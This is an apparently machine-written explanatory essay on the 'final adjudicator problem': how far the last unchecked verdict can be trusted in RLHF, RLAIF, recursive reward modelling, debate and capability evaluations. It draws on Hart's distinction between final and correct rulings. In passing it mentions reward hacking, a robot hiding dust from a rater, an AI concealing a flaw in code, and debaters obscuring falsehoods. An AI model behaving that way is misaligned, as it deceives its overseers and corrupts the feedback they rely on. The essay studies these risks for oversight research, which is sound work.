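# The final adjudicator problem in AI alignment

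## Where four alignment schemes stop: the last judge in each

AI alignment is research into making AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Most of its working methods use feedback. An AI system produces an answer or an action, a person or another system evaluates it, and training makes well-rated behaviour more common. Tests of finished systems also evaluate what the system produces, but they use the evaluations to score the system rather than train it.

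Someone can always check an evaluation. A second rater can repeat the first one's work, or an expert can audit both. But each extra check takes time and money, so every practical scheme stops somewhere. The *final judge* is the person, model or procedure at that point. The scheme accepts the final judge's *verdict* without further review and turns it into a reward or a score. The final adjudicator problem is the question of how far anyone can rely on this unchecked verdict.

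AI companies routinely use two of the four schemes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and capability evaluations. The other two, recursive reward modelling and debate, are mainly proposals for cases where an AI system's work is too difficult for its supervisors to judge directly.

### Raters, and the models that replace them

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The system in training, called the *policy*, tries something, receives a number, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. In a video game that number can be the score, but most of what people want from a chatbot has no such score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Asking which poem is better is different from asking who is the president of the United States. Writing the poem is a *fuzzy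 task*, meaning one that has no clear criteria of success and on which competent judges may differ.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a score. They showed non-experts pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a model to the choices and used its output as the reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

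The version that became standard for language models is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, and from such pairs the researchers fitted a *reward model*, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). The fitting rule turns the gap between two such numbers into a prediction:

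probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation-trained model to guard against *reward hacking*, which means getting a higher reward from a judge without doing the task better.

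The contractors are the final judges. The reward model assigns the rewards in that last step, but it estimates the contractors' choices, and the researchers tested it against more of those choices. It predicted the choices of contractors from its training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out contractors 69.6% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons. The researchers did write the labelling instructions and answer questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that the method aligned the language model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. But that influence comes before the ranking. Once a contractor has ranked a set of answers, the procedure uses the ranking unchanged, even though the contractor did not write the prompt and has to guess what its author wanted.

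*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a model instead of human contractors to compare answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant away from harmful answers. Humans oversaw harmlessness only through a written list of roughly ten principles. The feedback model received a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle from the list, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and then ran reinforcement learning much as in RLHF.

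The feedback model applied the principles to each pair of answers, and no person reviewed its choices. The people who wrote the principles could be called the final judges here too, but a principle does not rank two answers until something applies it. Bai and colleagues had earlier tested models as judges on 438 comparisons with a known better answer, and found that large models reasoning step by step were becoming competitive with preference models trained on human labels. Such a test measures how good a judge is on average, but does not catch a particular bad verdict during training.

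RLAIF has spread in large part because AI labels cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. He describes RLAIF as now a default method, although developers still pay for human labels.

### Recursive reward modelling

All of this requires a rater who can tell the better answer from the worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists work that an unaided person often cannot judge, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear late. It proposes training assistants to help the evaluator.

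Leike and colleagues' scheme depends on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging whether "yes" is the right answer may be no easier than answering the question. Evaluation is easier again if the system must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

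Jan Leike later defended the assumption in an essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, using peer review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper for the conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. That agreement is evidence that reviewers respond to something in common, but it doesn't show that they pick the good papers. Leike also gives counterexamples. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and if a reviewer may not run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it. The code case is more worrying because the AI system under evaluation could be the one that hid the flaw.

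Training goes in rounds. In step 1, a person trains an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling, looking at what it does and giving feedback. In step k, the agent from the previous round, Aₖ₋₁, helps the person evaluate a new agent, Aₖ. If Aₖ writes fantasy novels, for example, reading a whole novel for every reward would take the person too long. Instead, Aₖ₋₁ outlines the plot, checks the grammar and traces how the characters develop, and the person uses this to rate the novel.

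The rating of the novel depends on the plot summary. The summary is useful only if the assistant that wrote it learned to summarise well, and it learned from a person's ratings of earlier summaries. If another assistant helped with those ratings, the same condition applies to that assistant. The regress ends at A₁, which learned from a person who had no help. So a person gives the verdict at every level, with assistance at every level except the lowest, and all the other verdicts depend on the unaided ones. Leike describes the aim as being able to "reach the ground-truth using recursive human judgments". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act on their own, likewise calls the hierarchy "ultimately grounded in human judgement".

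Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the scheme to mathematical induction. The first agent is the base case, and the inductive step is the claim that each trustworthy assistant makes the next agent trustworthy. They leave open whether this step holds. Small mistakes by one assistant could grow into larger ones in the next agent, or training could dampen them. The assistants' checklist could also leave out some aspect of the novel, in which case the new agent may push that aspect in any direction.

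*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested with people and with AI systems whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, and whether judging a critique of that critique is easier still. It reports that this pattern can hold recursively. However, the last critique in the chain may still be too hard to judge reliably, and it goes to an evaluator whom nobody critiques.

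### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it up as a game:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
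5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each trains to win as often as it can.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one of the many lines of dispute the debaters could have followed, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. Because human time is expensive, developers could train a model to predict the judge's rulings and let it decide most of the debates.

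Debate rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and training a model to win also trains it to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and they tested it on a toy case. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs, one committed to the true digit and the other to a false one, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the truthful program won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters could compute that figure because they knew the correct digits, but nobody has the correct answers for the tasks they designed debate to handle.

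The theory behind debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. H runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as feasible. The range of questions H can decide depends on how much debate it reads.

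- With no debaters it computes H(q) alone, which covers the class of problems P.
- With one debater the question becomes ∃x H(q, x), or "is there a proposal x that the judge accepts?" This is the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.
- With two debaters and one turn each it becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "does Alice have an opening x that survives every reply y?"
- Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE.

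PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for an exponentially long time. One example is perfect play in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof is short because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers.

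The complexity argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the theorist can choose the judge, H, to suit the problem. A human judge can't be tailored in this way. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments only as analogies.

Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, illustrates the theorem. A judge can quickly test any single number for primality, but nobody can test them all. In the debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until a single number remains.

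For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She correctly counts four from 1 to 8, so she has to claim three from 9 to 16, where there are two. Bob challenges her count for 9 to 16. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12, which is right, and two from 13 to 16, which is wrong. Bob challenges her count for 13 to 16. She claims one prime in the pair 13 and 14, so she has to claim another in the pair 15 and 16, which contains none. Bob challenges that claim, and Alice must say which of the two numbers is prime. She picks 15. The judge checks it, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

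If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. A debate over the range up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred halvings, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and one primality test. That test decides the dispute, so a judge who mistook 15 for a prime would have ruled for the false total.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later calculated how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes down every intermediate value of a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value at that step and the two values that feed into it. For a computation of s elementary logical operations, this is at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits when s is about a million. The paper also proves that a number of bits logarithmic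 in the input size is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

Real disputes can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that submits a large software change and a second system that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces through the function. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that production runs a different version from the one documented. A person can now look up the version and rule without understanding the rest of the change. The example goes smoothly because the reviewer can find the flaw. A dishonest debater may instead split an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to settle, which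 is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Researchers now also study debate as a direct source of rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares a weaker judge's labels after a debate with its labels after *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues one side to the judge. Even so, the evidence for debate was still mainly theoretical in September 2026, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

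### Human judgement as an oracle

Proofs about human judges run into the difficulty that nobody has the program a human judge runs. Theorists get round it with a device from complexity theory, the *oracle*, a box that answers each question put to it in a single step, with no account of how. In the model of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the box O stands for human judgement, along with any other outside feedback such as search results. It takes a question written as a string of l zeros and ones and returns a single bit:

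O : {0,1}ˡ → {0,1}

O takes a question such as "Does this clause oblige the tenant to pay for repairs?" and returns 1 or 0. Mᴼ(x) is the result of running a procedure M on an input x when M may consult O along the way, much as written instructions might tell their reader to ask a lawyer at certain points.

Both debaters and the judge's procedure may consult O. When the judge's procedure does so, an actual person answers. When a debater does so, it predicts what a person would answer, based on its training. Only the judge's queries take human time, so the theorists try to keep them few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to verify a computation of any polynomial length. For a contract written by an AI system, this would mean showing a rater the same small number of sentences however long the contract is. After training,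 no person takes part in the debate, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

"Correct" in this framework means correct according to the oracle O. The theorists use a procedure that consults O to define which questions have the answer yes, so a debate that reaches the same answer as that procedure succeeds by definition. The 2023 model lets O be random, with answers that vary from one query to the next, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result then makes the outcome more reliable. But the basic notation has no symbol for a wrong answer from O. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call O "the ground-truth oracle" in 2026, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) keeps the same set-up and aim of using few queries.

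### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Somebody or something has to mark the answers, and there are four common arrangements.

An answer key is the simplest final judge. A program compares the system's final answer with a stored one and counts the matches. An automatic test instead checks whether the output works. A test suite runs a submitted program and examines what it does, and a proof checker goes through a formal proof step by step. Many different programs can pass the same suite, while a key usually admits one answer. No person takes part in the marking, but people have often been involved earlier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that such a set-up "retains human influence in the target attached to each task". A key is in effect a verdict that someone gave in advance. Developers also use keys and test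 suites in training, where a match or a passed test becomes the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Human graders judge a model's outputs when no answer key is possible. This is one reason Ouyang and colleagues used their contractors' preferences as the main measure of InstructGPT. Only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models was classification and question answering, which automatic metrics measure well, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

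Model graders do the same job as human labellers for less money. Ouyang and colleagues used both to measure toxic language, sending outputs to human labellers and to an automatic scorer called Perspective API. A newer practice is to give the grading model a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five mysterious artefacts for an exhibition. The score combines a rule that the answer must contain exactly five distinct artefacts, which anyone can verify by counting, with a criterion that the language should stimulate curiosity, which is left entirely to the grading model's judgement.

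Side by side, the stopping points are as follows.

| Scheme | Last judge | What it judges | What the verdict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | The contractor who ranks the answers | Which answer to a prompt is better | The reward model, and through it the policy's rewards |
| RLAIF | A feedback model with a written principle | Which of two answers fits the principle better | The preference model, and through it the policy's rewards |
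| Recursive reward modelling | A person, unaided for the first agent and assisted after that | The assistants' help, then the harder work | Each agent's rewards, and so the help available for evaluating the next agent |
| Debate | A human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's rulings | The exchange, which may come down to one narrow point | Which debater receives the reward |
| Capability evaluation | An answer key, an automatic test, a human grader or a model grader | The final answer, or how well the output works or reads | The score, and any decision that rests on it |

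## Final is not the same as correct

Each of these schemes treats its last verdict as settled, but a settled verdict can still be wrong. In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) distinguished being final from being correct, in reply to sceptics who hold that the law is whatever the courts say it is. A supreme court has the last word, and calling its decision wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. The sceptics conclude that there is nothing for the court to be wrong about.

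### The scorer and the scoring rule

Hart replies with the example of a game that at first has no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree, despite their competing interests. Then they appoint a scorer and add a rule that makes the scorer's rulings final. Disputes now end quickly, but the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or just mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though the ruling is wrong under the scoring rule.

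Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. The scorer can't make a mistake in that game, because there is no other rule to misapply. The scoreboards of the two games might look identical, but a player who says "that wasn't a run" in the ordinary game is applying the same rule as the scorer, without the scorer's authority, and may be right when the scorer is wrong, whereas a player in scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will say.

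The players could allow appeals against the scorer. Hart points out that someone has to hear the last appeal, and that this person can also make honest mistakes or abuse the position.

The philosopher John Searle held that an umpire who calls a player out both describes a fact and creates one. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on judicial decisions, discusses an objection from the legal theorist Ruiter. If a judge convicts someone who is innocent under the law, and the verdict creates the fact it describes, then the false verdict has made itself true. The paper responds by separating two things the judge does. The judge declares the accused guilty, which ends the dispute between the parties even if the declaration is mistaken. The judge also has to give the parties reasons for the decision, and they can attack those reasons. A contractor's ranking in RLHF does only the first. It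 settles which answer earns the higher reward, and the formula that fits the reward model has no place for reasons.

### Two ways to read an AI judge's verdict

Both of Hart's games have counterparts in AI training. A verdict (J) can be evidence of an *independent fact* (F), one that holds whatever the judge says. J should then match F, but it may not. Alternatively, the verdict can determine which answer is right. F is then defined as J, so the two cannot differ.

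For the sake of its proofs, the oracle model in the theory of debate defines a correct answer as whatever follows from the oracle's replies. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat human judgments as evidence instead. They propose modelling what a human evaluator believes about an AI system's behaviour and using that model to interpret the evaluator's feedback. Suppose a rater watches a video of a cleaning robot, doesn't notice that it has swept the dust under a rug, and gives it full marks. If the mark defines good cleaning, then hiding dust is good cleaning. If the mark is evidence from someone who believed the floor was clean, it suggests that the rater wants clean floors and that the robot should have done something else.

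Suppose an arithmetic test asks for the product of 17 and 24, which is 408, but the answer key has 418 because of a typing error. A model that answers 408 loses the mark, which is a *false fail*. The key determines the score, but it doesn't change the product. If the task were instead to guess what the key contains, it would be scorer's discretion and no longer a test of arithmetic.

**The quality of an essay.** No calculation produces the mark here, so it is tempting to think that the marker's opinion is all there is. Lawyers would say that the marker has discretion, but the word has several meanings. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out three that Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, distinguished:

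- the decision needs judgement, because nobody can apply the standard mechanically;
- no other official can review the decision;
- the person deciding has no standard to follow.

Dworkin imagines a sergeant whose orders are to choose his five most experienced men for a patrol. Choosing them takes judgement, but a sergeant who took five new recruits would disobey the order. If the order were to pick any five men, no choice of five could disobey it.

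An essay marker uses judgement and may have the final say, but usually has a standard to apply. If the instructions ask for a clear argument supported by evidence, a marker who skipped the second half of the essay has made a mistake. Hart described discretion in much this way in a November 1956 essay, placing it between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule, according to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*. Two careful markers might give the same essay 14 and 16 out of 20, and the final mark may as well settle the matter within that range, but a mark of 3 would be wrong even if it were final.

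There can be a standard for good essays even though nobody can list in advance everything that makes an essay good. Hart writes that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example is a promise to visit a friend, which you may break if someone else is dangerously ill and needs you. Promises are still binding, although nobody could list all such exceptions.

How much the marker gets to decide depends on the instructions. Shiner borrows the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's idea that the wording of a rule distributes power. A parent who tells a child to go out and have fun gives up nearly all control of the afternoon, while one who adds a boundary, a curfew and an hourly phone call keeps most of it. Similarly, an instruction to choose the better answer leaves almost everything to the marker, while a detailed rubric leaves most of the power with its author. The author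 can also make mistakes in the rubric. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to build better judges for AI systems, notes in *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* (2026) that even a perfect judge may be applying an incorrect or incomplete specification. If a rubric rewards length, a marker who follows it faithfully will give high marks to padded essays.

**Whether an action accords with a person's values.** Suppose an AI assistant turns down a job offer on a user's behalf, and the user approves. It is hard to see who else could overrule the user about their own values, but people do overrule themselves. If the user approved on Monday and learned on Friday that the job would have let them live near their parents, they might call Monday's approval a mistake. That only makes sense if the approval could be wrong about something.

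A community's judgements may settle some questions of this kind even though a single member's don't. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a trust game, in which one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. In one community the correct thing may be to return at least half, and a researcher could find this out by asking earlier players how much one should return, not how much people usually return. A single player can be mistaken about the answer, but it is less clear what it would mean for all of them to be mistaken.

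### The argument from the last verdict

Hart's distinction leads to a general argument about what feedback can achieve:

1. Every scheme stops at a verdict that it does not review.
2. Nothing inside the scheme distinguishes a wrong last verdict from a right one.
3. Training and scores follow the verdict.

Therefore, the scheme secures agreement with the judge, and not with whatever the judge was supposed to be judging.

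A developer might deny premise 1 by saying that no verdict has to be the last. Two raters could check each other's work, an expert could audit a random sample, and anyone could reopen a case by complaining. This would probably reduce mistakes, but it would only move the stopping point. If the two raters continue until they agree, their agreement is the last verdict. If an expert audits a sample, the expert has the last word on those cases and the rest go unaudited. The developer could also discover a mistake months later and retrain the model. Hart considers the legal equivalent, where a legislature overturns the effect of a court's decision. The legislature has to pass a law because the decision stood in the courts.

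So premise 1 still holds, but it implies nothing about how often the last verdict is wrong. A proof checker is also a last judge, and its verdicts are reliable enough that leaving them unreviewed does little harm.

Premise 2 is too strong, because a judge's own uncertainty can be a clue that it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI rater at Google DeepMind to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. On 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for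 those 280 sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The AI rater's confidence therefore helped to identify wrong ratings, but the rater gave more than half of them with higher confidence. An accuracy of 87.7% means about 236 ratings were wrong, of which about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The combined procedure accepted the other 125 or so without asking a person.

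In these figures, a rating counted as right if it matched a "golden" label, and the golden labels were themselves verdicts from high-quality human raters. If one of those raters made a mistake, anyone who rated the sentence correctly was marked wrong. The accuracy figures also depend on the researchers' decision to count ratings of "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution" as inaccurate.

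Premise 2 would be more defensible as the claim that nothing inside the scheme reveals a mistake the judge makes confidently and consistently. Someone involved may still know about the mistake. The batsman in Hart's game knows that he never moved, but his knowledge doesn't affect the score.

The best objection to premise 3 is that training follows the overall pattern of the verdicts rather than each one. A reward model fits many thousands of choices at once, so *random errors*, which vary from one judgment to the next, tend to cancel out, and the trained model can be more accurate than a typical label. Irving and colleagues allow for this when they write that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

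*Systematic errors*, which judges repeat on the same kind of case, don't cancel out, and they can be a large part of the total. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally difficult, a majority of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time:

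0.751⁵ + 5 × 0.751⁴ × 0.249 + 10 × 0.751³ × 0.249² ≈ 0.90

The actual gain was much smaller, so the raters must often have disagreed with the golden label on the same sentences. Either they made the same mistakes or some golden labels were wrong, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone. A model can sometimes learn to be more accurate than its labels, even when their errors are systematic, but training it to match the labels doesn't guarantee this. Premise 3 holds for systematic errors, at least as a tendency.

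With these corrections, the argument shows that a scheme secures agreement with the judge's consistent judgements, which will usually mean agreement with the facts as well if the judge is good. Models trained on feedback may still be mostly right, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the last verdict. Anyone can check 17 × 24 by doing the multiplication again, but it is unclear what the equivalent check would be for a person's values. There may be no need for one if a person's verdict is what makes an action accord with their values, because agreement with the judge would then be enough.

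### Bridgers and Steiner on human values

Bridgers, Jain and two colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this position in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. They argued for combining human and AI judgement in the oversight of AI systems. One of their reasons was that people will always have an advantage on questions about human values, where they are "definitionally more accurate" than an AI system or anything else that isn't human. They also noted that values change, and thought AI systems were unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

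Charlie Steiner, in the comments, called this a convenient assumption that works on easy problems but fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, so someone has to interpret the answers before acting on them. A person may also answer a question and then, when asked about that answer, reject it, perhaps saying that some other process, even an AI system, should decide. If people were accurate by definition, both the answer and the rejection would be correct.

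Bridgers replied for the authors that the two sides agreed more than they disagreed. She distinguished *empirical accuracy* from *definitional accuracy*. People under time pressure, or with the wrong expertise or incentives, can be inaccurate about their own values and what those values imply. But something is a human value only if humans hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions, the action is by definition not in line with human values. She granted that the word "accuracy" could mislead and suggested saying instead that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values", a sentence Steiner accepted.

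The revision is substantial despite its friendly tone, because the new sentence treats human verdicts as evidence, which can be wrong. It keeps the definitional claim but applies it to what people would endorse under the best conditions instead of what a given rater says. In the paper that followed in October 2025, Jain and colleagues kept the original claim about definitional accuracy but changed "human values" to "human preferences". This is easier to defend, since people seem to be better authorities on what they prefer than on what their values require. But it also covers less, because a preference can differ from what a person's values require. The user in the earlier example did prefer to turn down the job on Monday, which doesn't establish that turning it down fit the user's values.

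How to use the evidence remained in dispute. Bridgers wanted to improve the conditions in which people make judgements by adding deliberation, a wider range of expertise and help from AI. She described how people might write a constitution for an AI system. Carefully chosen participants would discuss a series of questions, and the AI system would turn their answers into a draft and show what it implied in various scenarios. They would then criticise the draft, and the system could challenge criticisms that conflicted with what they had said earlier.

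Steiner summed up this approach as "If humans are inaccurate, let's strive to make them more accurate", and thought it would fail. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings. Some might regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human rather than errors to remove. People's conclusions also change with fairly arbitrary things, such as what they have read or how someone framed the argument, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of accuracy. He wanted AI systems to learn an idea of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. The committee reviewing the constitution is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI system could predict its response. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Steiner added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

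Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate, or that the AI system had learned a robust idea of human values. She argued that checking this would require some human input, though perhaps much less than today's training, and that the input would have to continue because values change and systems may drift. She also worried that a system able to predict people perfectly could use its predictions to deceive them.

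Bridgers makes the stronger argument in this last exchange. If people check the predictions, they are still the final judges, only less often. Otherwise, the predictor is the final judge, and its mistakes are as hard to see as anyone else's. But her reply doesn't answer Steiner's point about inconsistency. If the committee would say one thing on Tuesday and another on Thursday, testing the predictor against Tuesday's meeting shows only that it can predict that meeting.

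It is also unclear whether the proposal would work in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues wrote in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (April 2026) that it was still an open question whether combined human and AI judgement can beat either alone on realistic tasks. Jain has left DeepMind to work on this at Sampura Research, which plans a public leaderboard of judges. A commenter on its announcement asked how the leaderboard would handle topics such as dependence on AI companions, where reasonable people could disagree about the verdict. To rank judges on those cases, Sampura would need someone to supply the correct verdicts.

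### The idealised judge

Bridgers's best conditions belong to a long tradition of defining what is right by what an improved version of a person would say. In moral philosophy, ideal observer theory holds that calling something good means that a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Irving and Askell apply the idea to AI alignment. They point out that people's direct answers can be wrong because people have biases and may lack knowledge, as when deciding whether an injury was malpractice takes both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, also need more thought than a person can give them. Irving and Askell suggest defining alignment by the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in seeing their own biases. They call this *reflective equilibrium*, a philosophers' term for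 the point at which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together.

This definition keeps the person as the authority while allowing their actual verdicts to be wrong. Monday's approval was a mistake because the user would have withdrawn it with more information. In Hart's terms, the definition restores a scoring rule, although an odd one, because the correct score is the one the scorer would give if sober, well informed and in no hurry.

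The original proposal for debate, by Irving and colleagues, contains a more practical version. A debate ends when the losing side resigns because it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling ready to decide isn't enough, because in their holiday example the judge might feel sure of an answer after each statement and then change it after the next. Researchers can partly test whether the judge's opinion has settled by asking for it after each statement. If every new statement still reverses it near the end, the debate has not converged.

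But a judge can also stop changing their mind because they are stubborn. Irving and colleagues raise this worry themselves. People tend to evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge believes may win whatever the other side says. The verdict would then be false even though no further argument would change it.

It is also unclear whether reflection would lead a person to one particular answer. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a human as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such being, removing the errors may not leave anyone with definite views. Steiner's remark about reading lists illustrates the problem. Someone might settle on different values depending on the order in which they read a set of books, with no obvious mistake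 in either case. Irving and Askell accept that the concept may not be well defined for humans, and they expect people to disagree even after ideal reflection.

Even if the idealised judge has a definite opinion, nobody can ask for it. Training needs an actual reward, which has to come from an actual judge. A person who deliberates for a month, a panel of experts or a model that predicts what people would say on reflection may judge better than a hurried contractor, but their verdicts could still differ from the ideal one.

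Irving and Askell offer a partial solution. If a system detects that a question depends on an unresolved disagreement, it can choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or delay and let people think further. They admit that delay isn't always possible, for instance when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve one way or the other. The system or its supervisor also still has to identify correctly which questions are unresolved.

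A defender of the idealised judge can also say that a standard may be useful even if nobody can meet it. If one procedure gives the judge a relevant fact and another withholds it, the first is presumably closer to the ideal. This is reasonable, but extra help doesn't always bring a judge closer. When Jain and colleagues showed human raters the AI rater's search results and quoted evidence, the raters' individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the raters also saw the AI rater's reasoning, judgements and confidence, they did not do significantly better than with no help. The researchers could tell which kind of help worked by comparing the answers with golden labels, but nobody has such labels for what a person would value after unlimited reflection. If a panel changes its mind after a month of deliberation, we therefore can't check whether its members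 have moved closer to their considered values.

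## How human and AI judges go wrong

Researchers have no answer key for verdicts about someone's considered values, but they can test judges on questions whose answers they already know. Such tests measure how often a judge is wrong and can show how much of the error is systematic. Training on many verdicts doesn't average out systematic error.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks out of 100, and a marker who likes long essays tends to give it 5 too many. The marker's mood and attention also push each mark up or down, typically by about 10. The mark on reading number i is then

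markᵢ = 60 + 5 + eᵢ

The 5 is the systematic error, and eᵢ is the random error, which averages zero. If the marker could read the essay n times, forgetting it each time, and take the average mark, the expected squared error would be

b² + σ²/n

where b is the systematic error (5) and σ is the typical size of the random error (10). Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 11 marks for one reading, 7 for four readings and 5.1 for a hundred. More readings shrink only the second term, so the error never falls below 5.

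Repeating a pass-or-fail judgement and taking the majority verdict can make an error more likely. Suppose a judge passes a particular faulty program 60% of the time. The majority of five separate judgings passes it 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 passes it 85%. Repetition makes the majority more likely to match the verdict the judge usually gives on that program, and a judge who is right about most programs may still usually be wrong about this one.

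Whether repeated marking reduces an error also depends on whether the markers share it. If one marker favours long essays, adding a second who doesn't care about length would reduce the error, but a hundred markers who all favour long essays would agree on the wrong mark.

### Getting the same verdict twice

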